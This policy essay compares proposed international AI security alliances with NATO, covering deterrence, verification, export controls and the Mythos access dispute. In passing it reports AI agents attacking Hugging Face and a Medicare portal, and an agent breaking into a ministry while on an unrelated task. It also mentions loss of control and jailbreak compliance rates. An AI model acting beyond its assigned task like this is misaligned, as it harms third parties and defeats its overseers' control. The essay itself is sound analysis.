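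The design suits pre-release testing. A small circle of skilled countries can devise the tests, as long as the wider circles include the countries most likely to skip testing.

National governments, rather than the joint body in the smallest circle, would regulate companies, so a member could be punished only by losing access to the shared work. The United States would give up some secrecy about what its models can do and how it would defend against them. Zelikow and colleagues cite a history that should worry American partners. Britain and the United States developed nuclear weapons together during the Second World War, but the relationship broke down afterwards and took years to repair.

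The riskiest part of the plan is for the inner circle to train models specifically to be capable of terrible harm, in order to learn how to detect and counter such models. A thief who got hold of one would have a weapon, and a rival that heard about the work could reasonably suspect a weapons programme. Zelikow and colleagues call the work a "morally challenging necessity". They compare it to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous pathogens behind elaborate safeguards, and they want governments to regulate the laboratories just as strictly. Good security would reduce the risk of theft, but it would probably increase the rival's suspicion, because outsiders could see even less of the work.

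They don't think a treaty with rivals can come first. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first agreement on nuclear weapons, and did so only after the worst confrontation of the Cold War.

### Allies as customers

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already calls for exporting hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In return, the White House wants key allies to adopt matching export controls, so that they don't supply adversaries with technology the United States is withholding.

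The White House also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. It is worried about leakage through other sellers, which only those sellers' governments can stop. This isn't free-riding in the economist's sense, since a seller can refuse to supply a chip.

The plan backs the duty to match American controls with penalties. If allies fill orders that American companies must refuse, it recommends using secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American export controls to foreign products made with American technology. The United States can impose both on its own. The plan offers allies no vote and no promise of defence.

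The Department of Commerce has turned the export half of the plan into a sales programme. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages, from chips to applications, for American officials to promote abroad. The department's website describes the packages as a "menu" for "foreign buyers" (U.S. Department of Commerce). Companies had submitted 78 applications by the close of the first round, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

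An ally that bought well-defended American systems might be safer than before, but it would have reason to worry that its supplier could cut it off. The Atlantic Council's brief on allies reports a fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American systems to force a diplomatic agreement. Governments that share this fear have begun to favour their own suppliers, which defeats the purpose of the programme.

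The administration has partly answered the complaint. At a summit in India in 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, announced that the programme would combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology, and that new financing would help buyers pay. The Atlantic Council wants the United States to go further and promote "allied stacks", in which allies supply some of the essential parts. Each side could then interrupt the other's supply, so each would have a reason not to do so first. NATO's nuclear sharing similarly lets either side stop a joint mission.

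### Starting without Washington

Under another 2026 proposal, the allies would start on their own. France, Britain and the European Union, or any group of willing countries, would found a coalition that any country could join. It could start with just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and might at first run a shared research centre. Canada, Japan and South Korea could join later, and eventually the United States and China.

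The members could pool their positions in the chip supply chain to bargain with both big powers for access to frontier models and for safer models. This builds on Belfield's point that the allies own things the United States needs, though the plan's author is more confident than Belfield that they would use this power.

The final goal, much more ambitious than anything in NATO, is an international organisation that would control most of the world's computing power for frontier AI, develop models at a few closely watched sites, and share the resulting technology among its members. The proposal follows the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952. Governments would appoint the new organisation's leaders, and a parliament could dismiss them.

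The penalties would grow with the offence. A country that misused AI would first lose the most advanced models, then all advanced models, and finally much of its general computing power. Members could also switch off a dangerous project without the organisation's consent. Under the proposal, about 30% of them might be enough, so in a group of ten, any three could do it. As a last resort, a state could attack a data centre with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities.

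The leading state would give up more under this plan than under any of the others. It would lose control of its frontier AI development, which a minority of foreign governments could halt. The paper argues that the United States has more to lose from a world in which nuclear-armed rivals fear that American AI will leave them defenceless, and might attack before it does. European states would put pressure on the United States by announcing that they might act against AI projects that threatened them, beginning with trade restrictions and sabotage. They would also make the French and British nuclear forces harder to destroy.

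The second part of this plan seems likely to undermine the first. A coalition that hoped to attract the United States would be warning it of possible attacks on its data centres, while most members relied on American troops and intelligence for their defence. The author insists that this would be a warning, not a threat, and that an attack would come only after every milder step had failed, but admits being unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

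The plan cites the Coal and Steel Community, which was operating a little over two years after France proposed it, as evidence that states can move fast. But the same six countries signed a treaty for a European army in 1952, and the French parliament rejected it two years later. The six were willing to put coal under a common authority, but France, at least, was not willing to do the same with its soldiers. The failed army is the closer precedent for the plan if governments come to see frontier AI as the main source of military power, as it assumes they will.

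### NATO as a buyer of AI

Since building a new alliance is so difficult, governments might prefer to use NATO, which has been working on AI for years. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, give three motives for this work. Machines can make up for the shrinking number of young Europeans available to serve. Allies that develop a technology early can set standards for its safe and ethical use. The allies also want to stay ahead of Russia and China.

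NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, contains six principles for using AI in defence. The use must be lawful, and people must remain responsible for it and be able to understand how a system reached its results. Systems must be reliable, operators must be able to switch them off if they misbehave, and developers must try to reduce bias. The allies later set up a review board to turn these principles into practical standards.

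Two programmes help bring in new technology. An accelerator called DIANA gives start-ups grants and access to test sites. The NATO Innovation Fund invests €1 billion from 24 allies in young companies. The United States is not one of them and has little need to be, because, as Herzog and Kunertova note, it spends several times as much on emerging technology each year as all of Europe.

NATO also became a user of frontier models in November 2026, when OpenAI announced at a NATO conference in Izmir, Turkey, that the alliance would get access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. According to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*, NATO will use it to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm security holes, and develop and test fixes. Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications and information agency, called such models "a generational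 leap in cybersecurity". OpenAI already had similar partnerships with the European Union's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

This is adoption, meaning that an alliance uses AI for its own work. Governance would instead mean setting rules for how companies and governments build, secure, test and release AI. Adoption can still help with AI security. If NATO staff use Daybreak to find a flaw in widely used software and the maker publishes a patch, operators outside the alliance can install it too.

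But adoption gives NATO little control over the supplier. Although OpenAI said it was fully committed to NATO's principles of responsible use, NATO has no power to test the company's next model before release or to make it report a break-in by one of its AI agents. The American government could also interrupt access, as it did with Anthropic's most cyber-capable models in June 2026.

NATO could take on some governance with its existing tools. The allies could set common security standards for data centres and refuse to buy from companies that fail to meet them. They could also count spending on data centre security towards the 1.5% of GDP pledged for broader security. They might even give each ally a target for protecting the frontier models on its territory, and an ally could not veto its own target if all the others agreed to it. These steps would help against theft and cyberattack, and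 none would require a new treaty.

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are essential to the chip supply chain but are not NATO members, and the countries that are members disagree about China. Herzog and Kunertova recall that some allies signed contracts with the Chinese company Huawei for mobile networks while others banned it, and that President Emmanuel Macron warned Europeans in 2023 against becoming "America's followers". Since NATO decides by consensus, a single ally could block any policy of denying technology to China. In response to doubts about NATO's role, Herzog and Kunertova argue that it is still the only organisation where European and North American leaders coordinate on security every day. They think it could lead on military uses of new technology if it overhauled its habits, though that is a more modest task than governing the companies that build frontier models.

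### The designs beside NATO

None of the five new designs takes NATO as its model. MeriTalk compares the American plan to NATO, and Belfield mentions NATO mainly as a group of allies that the United States trusts with secrets. In the table, "none stated" means the designer did not specify one.

| Design | Who may join | What members owe | What they share | Who decides | Penalty for a breach | What the leading state gives up | Who compares it with NATO |
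|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | European states that all members agree to invite | Their own defence, and such help to an attacked ally as each thinks necessary | Plans, command, standards, a small budget | All members, by consensus | None | The power to act through NATO without the others' consent | – |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Export controls, common risk rules, safeguards against repression | Chips, chipmaking equipment, AI defences | Each state for itself; no joint procedure stated | None stated beyond loss of benefits | Exclusive use of its chips; some freedom for its companies | Not Amodei |
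| Belfield's partnership | US allies and leading Western companies | Money, chips, energy, researchers, strict security | Computing clusters and access to models | The United States, after consulting | None stated | Some benefits and secrecy | Not Belfield, who prefers the Joint Strike Fighter |
| Zelikow and colleagues' inner circle | A few capable allies, starting with Britain | Contributions to secret threat research, not yet defined | Test results and countermeasures | National governments | None stated | Some secrecy about its models | Not the designers, who cite nuclear sharing and the Five Eyes |
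| The White House's AI alliance | Any willing country | Export controls that match America's | American technology, for sale | The United States | Tariffs and wider American export controls | Very little | MeriTalk |
| European-led coalition, in its final form | Any country | Frontier computing under common control | Models, computing power and new technology | A common authority, with checks by its members | Loss of models, then of computing power; force as a last resort | Control of its own frontier development | Not the author, who cites the Coal and Steel Community |

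## Where the comparison with NATO holds for AI and where it fails

NATO works by warning outsiders that an attack on one member will bring in the others. The warning helps only against an outsider whom the members can identify and deter, and only if they have forces to send. An AI alliance could use this method if AI security met six conditions that the defence of Western Europe met, at least roughly, in 1949. The conditions are a common outside adversary, attacks that the victim can trace, means of defence that states own, capabilities that others can observe, years to build, and a leader that is not a main source of the danger.

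### A common adversary

NATO's founders disagreed about Germany, Algeria and much else, but they all feared the Soviet Union. For AI, the obvious candidate for a shared threat is China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also accuses Chinese labs of large-scale "distillation attacks", in which they train a cheaper imitation of an American model on its answers. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to want them restrained. Still, an alliance could plausibly do something about state theft and state hacking.

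Allied governments disagree about China, though, and many AI dangers threaten China too. An engineered pathogen would kill people in Shanghai as readily as in Chicago, and a model that escaped its developer's control might do the same. In 1949, NATO was guarding against the Soviet Union itself. The first condition therefore holds for theft and cyberattack by states, but fails for biological misuse and loss of control.

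### Attacks that the victim can trace

CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression* divides Article 5 into three elements: an armed attack, agreement among the allies that it is one, and each ally's choice of response. If Soviet tanks had crossed into West Germany, the allies would have known who sent them and settled the first two elements within hours. After an attack through a computer network, they may disagree about who launched it and whether it counts as an armed attack.

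Deterrence is weaker when allies are unsure who attacked them. In the earlier example, an attacker who stood to gain 10 or lose 40 would break even if the chance of an American response was 20%. For a hidden attack, the chance of a response is the chance that the allies identify the attacker multiplied by the chance that they then act. To deter a hidden attack, allies who are 60% likely to act against a known attacker therefore need more than a 33% chance of identifying the attacker. If they are only 30% likely to act, they need more than a 67% chance.

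AI companies can trace some misuse, because customers run the models on the companies' servers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that foreign actors, some of them based in China, Russia and Iran, had used its models for hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Google found similar misuse of its own model, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). But an address in Iran doesn't prove that the Iranian government gave the order, and an attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on their own hardware leaves no record with any company. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. AI attacks meet this condition some of the time, often depending on whether a private company has records and is willing to share them.

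### Defences that states own

Private companies build frontier AI models, as they built NATO's tanks, but armies bought the tanks and could use them without asking the manufacturer. Most frontier models stay on their developers' computers, and the developers can change or withdraw them.

The American government can at least give these companies orders, as it did through the export controls of June 2026. At about the same time, half a dozen of Anthropic's engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Other allies cannot give the suppliers such orders. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) concludes that the European allies must be able to use AI in defence, especially the most advanced models, without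 the United States, and that they will have to build a European AI industry to do so.

Some defence doesn't need a government. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025, according to Anthropic. But mutual defence between states requires each state to have the capabilities it promises, and almost no country except the United States has frontier AI of its own. If Denmark promised to defend Poland with frontier AI today, it would have to rent that AI from an American company.

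### Capabilities that others can observe

Governments could count divisions and missile silos, partly from aircraft and satellites. Anthropic admits, in a report quoted by Goldstein, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The computers used for training also do harmless work. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability that countries compete over by securing chips, factories, talent and energy.

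Inspectors can at least count AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team, would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The difficulty is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a model takes *N* chips to train today, it will take about

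N / 3ᵗ

of the same chips after *t* years, for a training run of the same length. A project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 41 after five years. An inspector who started by looking for warehouses would end up looking for cupboards. The proposal would therefore restrict AI research as well as chips. Verifying that would mean interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

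Allies could open their data centres to one another, much as they examine one another's defence plans in NATO. Between rivals, the condition holds only for large projects, and it will hold for fewer of them as algorithms improve.

### Years in which to build

The allies signed the North Atlantic Treaty a little over fourteen months after Bevin's letter to Washington, and they took another twenty months to choose a supreme commander. They had that time because the Soviet Union did not attack.

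In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sees unreleased models, but he has given no calculation that outsiders could check. If he is even roughly right, a treaty negotiated at the pace of 1948 would not be finished before such an attack.

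Slowing AI development would give them more time. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow it through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make models safer. Without such a delay, the condition probably fails for a full institution, but it may hold for a short treaty, since an AI alliance could sign the treaty first and build the organisation later, as NATO's founders did.

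### A leader that is not a main source of the danger

In 1949, the United States offered European governments protection against a danger that came from outside the United States. None of them worried that an accident at an American tank factory would wreck their own ministries.

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). American companies made the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. An international relations scholar writing in Business Standard argues that an unregulated American AI industry threatens the United States more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would. That is hard to prove, since neither danger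 has fully materialized. Either way, much of the risk to an ally comes from its protector's own companies, which operate under laws the ally has no vote on.

AI fails this condition more clearly than any other. It is also the condition the leading state could do most to fix on its own, through domestic regulation.

### Three attacks and one clause

The NATO treaty commits members to help when there is "an armed attack against one or more of them in Europe or North America". Suppose an AI alliance adopted the same clause, and three things then happened. A rival state stole the weights of a member's best model. A small group in a country outside the alliance used AI to make a pathogen and released it in a member's capital. An American company's AI agent broke into a Danish ministry while working on an unrelated task.

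| | Stolen weights | Pathogen | Agent in the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an armed attack? | Not as governments usually understand the term | Probably, once someone releases it | Only if the damage is severe |
| Does it come from outside the alliance? | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not from a government | No |
| Could a threat of joint retaliation have prevented it? | Possibly | Probably not | No, if no human ordered it |

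Article 5 comes closest to fitting the theft of a frontier model. The thief is a foreign state with trade and power to lose, and the members share an interest in punishing it. But governments constantly spy on one another without treating it as war. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, deciding case by case, but it meant attacks as harmful as conventional ones. An AI alliance would have to state in advance that stealing a frontier model counts as an attack, and agree on penalties short of force, such as cutting off the thief's supply of chips. It would also need minimum security standards for data centres, because retaliation cannot undo the theft.

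NATO has some experience of the second kind of attack. The allies invoked Article 5 the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on condition that the attacks had come from abroad. Three weeks later they accepted American evidence that they had. An alliance could use such a clause to punish a government that had sheltered the makers of the pathogen. But by then the disease would have spread, and people who expect to die for their cause are hard to deter.

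Protection against the pathogen depends on stopping the group from getting AI help, and an alliance of democracies leaves out some of the labs with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, when testers used a common jailbreak (a way to get round a model's refusals). Anthropic presents these figures as a reason for democracies to stay ahead of China, but they are at least as good a reason to bring Chinese labs under common rules.

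If Denmark invoked Article 5 over the break-in at its ministry, the United States would owe it help against an American company, and could refuse to agree that an attack had taken place. Article 4, the duty to consult, would be more useful, because it doesn't require the threat to come from outside the alliance. But consultations would not shut down the agent, so Denmark would need someone with the power to order the company to stop it within hours, a deadline for the company to report what had happened, and a right to compensation.

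Part of that machinery may already be on its way. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. A treaty could also require the evaluators to warn the government of any country whose systems an AI agent has entered.

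Writing a collective defence clause is easier than making it effective. NATO notes that the European Union and the Organization of American States have such clauses too, and attributes the unusual power of Article 5 to the allies' military coordination and combined strength.

### A wartime coalition of rivals

MIRI's distinction between alliances, which deter threats, and coalitions, which defeat them, matters most when the people building superintelligence don't believe it is dangerous. Threatening to punish developers works only if they think the punishment would outweigh the gain. Those who expect superintelligence to bring them unlimited wealth and power may accept almost any punishment, so other countries would have to make the project physically impossible.

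MIRI lists seven coalitions in which rivals or open enemies fought on the same side. Athens and Sparta joined against Persia in 481 BC. Spain and Venice fought the Ottoman fleet together in 1571, though they were competing for dominance of the Mediterranean. More recently, the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. Governments can also spend enormous sums if they are frightened enough. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual national income on the war.

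Scher and colleagues turn the idea into a draft agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and other powerful states could join later. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, though DeepSeek's R1 model has already used about four times that many. Smaller runs, down to 10²², would need approval and monitoring. Members would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions on countries that refused to join, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

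The best argument for this plan is that any narrower group leaves someone free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, a third party would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The historical comparison is weaker than the strategic argument. The United States and the Soviet Union became partners after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had bombed Pearl Harbor. Nothing has yet attacked both the United States and China. MIRI expects the threat to become clearer with time, and the Hugging Face incident helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. But a warning clear enough to make both governments act might itself be a catastrophe.

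The wartime allies also had less to verify. Each could see that the others were fighting, whereas a halt to AI development requires each side to prove that it has stopped. The United States and Britain also hid the atomic bomb project, the technology that most resembles frontier AI, from their Soviet ally, which spied on it.

Duration is another problem. By MIRI's dates, none of its seven coalitions lasted more than ten years, while the halt the same team proposes could last for decades. The truce between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists was breaking down long before Japan surrendered. MIRI sees an advantage in coalitions being temporary, because members can plan for what follows, as the Western allies did when they designed the post-war financial system in 1944. That is reasonable if researchers learn to build superintelligence safely within a few years. If they take thirty years,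 the coalition will have to become an institution with permanent inspectors and a budget.

### Inspectors for friends and rivals

Such inspectors already exist for nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the other members promised never to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them.

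Ryan (2026) cites this precedent against Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute. He agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger and about giving governments the power to block unsafe models. But he says that managing the danger takes verification and legitimacy, which a closed group is badly placed to provide. Inspectors have to go where the risks are, including countries the group distrusts, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Many poorer countries have few spare hospital beds and weak cyberdefences, so an AI-assisted attack would hurt them badly, yet they appear in Amodei's plan only as possible recipients of its benefits.

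Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. Under his plan, the body that certifies the most dangerous systems, and could restrict them, would have wider membership than any coalition. He acknowledges that governments sometimes can't agree on inspections. They spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and abandoned the talks. Ryan treats this as a reason to start early, but it also suggests that the United States, whose consent he would need most, might refuse again.

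The nuclear treaty has a good record on the whole. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them, but the bomb has spread to far fewer countries than many people feared in the 1960s. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* attributes the IAEA's effectiveness partly to a staff independent enough to contradict the agency's most powerful member. In 2003 the agency's director told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, while the United States was preparing to invade.

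The Non-Proliferation Treaty's central bargain suits AI poorly because it stops a dangerous technology from spreading but does little to restrain the countries that already have it, and those countries produce the most capable AI models. MIRI rejects non-proliferation as a template for this reason, although it would borrow many of the treaty's tools. Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI, because the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

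Still, Ryan's precedent put inspectors from an international body inside countries that were not allies of one another, which NATO could not do. It did not replace American leadership, and Backovsky and Bryson argue that the system worked because the United States led it and a legitimate global institution ran it. NATO helped too, because West Germany could more easily renounce the bomb with American troops and weapons defending it. The United States belonged to both an exclusive alliance and a near-universal inspection system, and each made the other easier to sustain.

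### Why the first universal plan failed

The United States tried the universal approach first. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to control atomic energy in its first resolution. That June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with a plan under which an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

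The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. As Moscow saw it, Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans kept a monopoly, under an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. The Soviet government was also secretly building its own bomb. It abstained when the commission approved the plan in December, but its veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

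American choices contributed to the failure. Baruch added the clause on punishment and the veto, which was not in the earlier version that a committee under Dean Acheson had issued in March. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, while the commission was discussing how to abolish such weapons. Milder terms might also have failed, given how much Stalin wanted the bomb.

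The same dispute over which step comes first would arise with AI. The United States would want to inspect Chinese data centres before giving up its lead, and China would want that lead gone before it let inspectors in. Ryan hopes that governments can build institutions for AI before the danger arrives, which they failed to do with nuclear weapons. But the Baruch Plan was an early attempt of this kind, made when only the United States had the bomb, and the American head start was a large part of why the Soviet Union found the terms unacceptable.

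NATO was founded in 1949, eight years before the IAEA and nineteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. This favours starting with a smaller group, but the delay in reaching wider agreements was dangerous. By 1968 the two superpowers had well over 30,000 nuclear warheads between them.

Governments can make narrower agreements without first deciding who disarms. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (The Korea Times). Amodei's September essay treats agreement with authoritarian governments as the last and hardest of its three steps. He would require any such agreement to have strong verification, or to be limited enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His easier options include bans on particular dangerous uses and tests for acute risks. A broad limit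 on the rate of AI development is much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. The Institute for Progress recommends preparing verification measures through the official American dialogue with China.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one side protects itself in ways that make the other side less safe. The other side responds in kind, and both can end up worse off even though neither meant to attack. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, for example, each described itself as defensive.

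The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, because a model that finds security holes produces the same list whether its owner means to repair them or to break in. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could fix their software, but a Chinese analyst whom Anthropic quotes wrote that "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun."

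An alliance that shares chips among its members, denies them to China and pools AI for military use would look even more threatening. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the Americans gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China would likely spend more on its own chips and models and be less willing to admit inspectors.

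How much harm this would do depends on which game the two countries are playing. In the stag hunt described earlier, China should hold back if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to do the same. An alliance that lowered China's estimate from 60% to 40% would start a race that neither side wanted. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would already be racing, and the alliance could only make it race faster.

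Supporters of an alliance reply that a close race is the most dangerous kind. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argued in 2024 that every month of lead matters for safety, because competitors who fear being overtaken abandon caution. Anthropic now says that stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also says that safety talks with China are most promising when that lead is large.

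The argument about time is sound as far as it goes. If the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, it loses 1 − *s* months of lead every month, so the lead lasts for

L / (1 − s)

months. At half its rival's pace, a leader that starts 6 months ahead can be careful for a year before the rival draws level, and one that starts 24 months ahead can be careful for four years.

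It is less certain whether export controls would produce such a long lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which suggests that the controls have not yet driven China to make enough chips of its own. But Kumari cites a finding that some Chinese models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks in one set at around a fifth of the cost of American models, though American models remain better at the hardest tasks.

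The claim about bargaining power is weaker. A rival that has fallen behind has more reason to negotiate, but the leader has less reason to offer terms the rival can accept. In 1946 the United States had the largest possible lead, a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it got no agreement, and the monopoly ended three years later when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

A lead also protects nobody unless the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. Amodei says he would, within limits. President Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to keep its entire lead.

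## Who could lead on AI security

A government determined to keep its lead in AI can still protect its allies, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. The argument's fifth premise is that someone is able and willing to lead now. The United States is the obvious candidate because it leads in computing power and frontier models. Events in 2026 tested the willingness of the United States, China, the AI companies and several smaller countries to lead.

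### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security holes better than most human specialists. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, began testing it for cyberdefence and digital espionage.

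Germany and other European countries asked for access to the model as soon as Anthropic announced it. Britain was one of the few countries that could test it at first. Britain already worked with the United States on testing models, so it could offer expertise in return for access.

In early June the Trump administration imposed export controls that shut foreign governments and nationals out of Mythos and a related model, Fable. The White House also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*, the administration feared that someone could misuse such models to cause widespread destruction.

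Access had widened again by the time NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July, and Anthropic's partners included organisations in the European Union. The complaints continued, because European governments had learned that Washington could cut them off at short notice. The summit's official agenda hardly touched on the subject, but Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued beforehand that NATO had to adapt and that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first.

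Members of the Five Eyes had meanwhile urged world leaders to "swiftly" improve their defences against AI-powered attacks. The United States, the most powerful of the five, was therefore urging other countries to act quickly while it decided which of them could use the best tools for defence.

### Provision or leverage

The United States did accept a risk, as a provider would, when it widened access, because each new user is another place where the model could be stolen or leaked by a careless employee. But the companies built and supplied the models, and the government mostly gave permission. American firms also benefit when a German company repairs software that both countries use.

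Leverage means using control over access to get something else. According to Politico, which Stanciuc cites, this control gave Trump unusual leverage at the summit, though he does not seem to have demanded anything specific in return for access. An ally might still give way on an unrelated matter for fear of losing access.

Suppose that an ally's access to a model is worth 20 to the ally and 4 to the United States, which benefits from the ally's repairs. The United States also faces an expected loss of 10 from a possible leak. A purely self-interested American government would refuse access because it would lose 6 overall, even though the two countries together would gain 14. A condition could change that decision in either of two ways.

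| Condition for access | United States ends up with | Ally ends up with | Expected cost of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 20 | 10 |
| A trade concession worth 8 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Better security, which costs the ally 5 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

The United States gains slightly more from the trade concession, but the security condition makes both countries safer and increases their combined benefit. An ally therefore has reason to welcome strict conditions on how it guards a model, and to resist conditions unrelated to the danger.

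Washington most likely rationed the models in June and July for its own safety and gained leverage over its allies as a by-product. The Dukakis Institute calls this stewardship, but Washington did not tell the allies what they had to do to qualify for access, which a steward accountable to them would at least have done.

European governments are trying to reduce their dependence on the United States. Helsing, a German company whose software is used in fighter jets and in drones over Ukraine, agreed in 2025 to develop military AI with Mistral, the French company closest to being a European rival to OpenAI. Success would weaken American leverage. It would also create more places where valuable models could be stolen, so Europe would have to spend heavily on guarding its models as well as building them.

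### Orders on access, promises on safety

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said that the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he conceded that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, but promised to block any international regulation that could restrain it.

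This rules out an international authority while Trump is in office. It still allows agreements that each government carries out itself, and his administration was negotiating one with China at the time.

The administration could also use its authority over American companies without any other country's consent. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it covers only the companies that signed it. Still, a good auditor might catch a weakness that a company's own staff had missed, and the company would risk embarrassment if it ignored the warning.

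This contrasts with June. Washington used compulsory orders to decide who could have the strongest models, and a voluntary accord to influence how safely companies build and run them. Safety matters at least as much as access to an ally whose ministry an American AI agent might break into. Binding safety rules would cost American companies money and might reduce their lead, so they are a better test of leadership than export controls.

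### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That aim is a sensible place for rivals to start, because a terrorist with a capable model threatens both countries and neither can keep such models out of circulation on its own.

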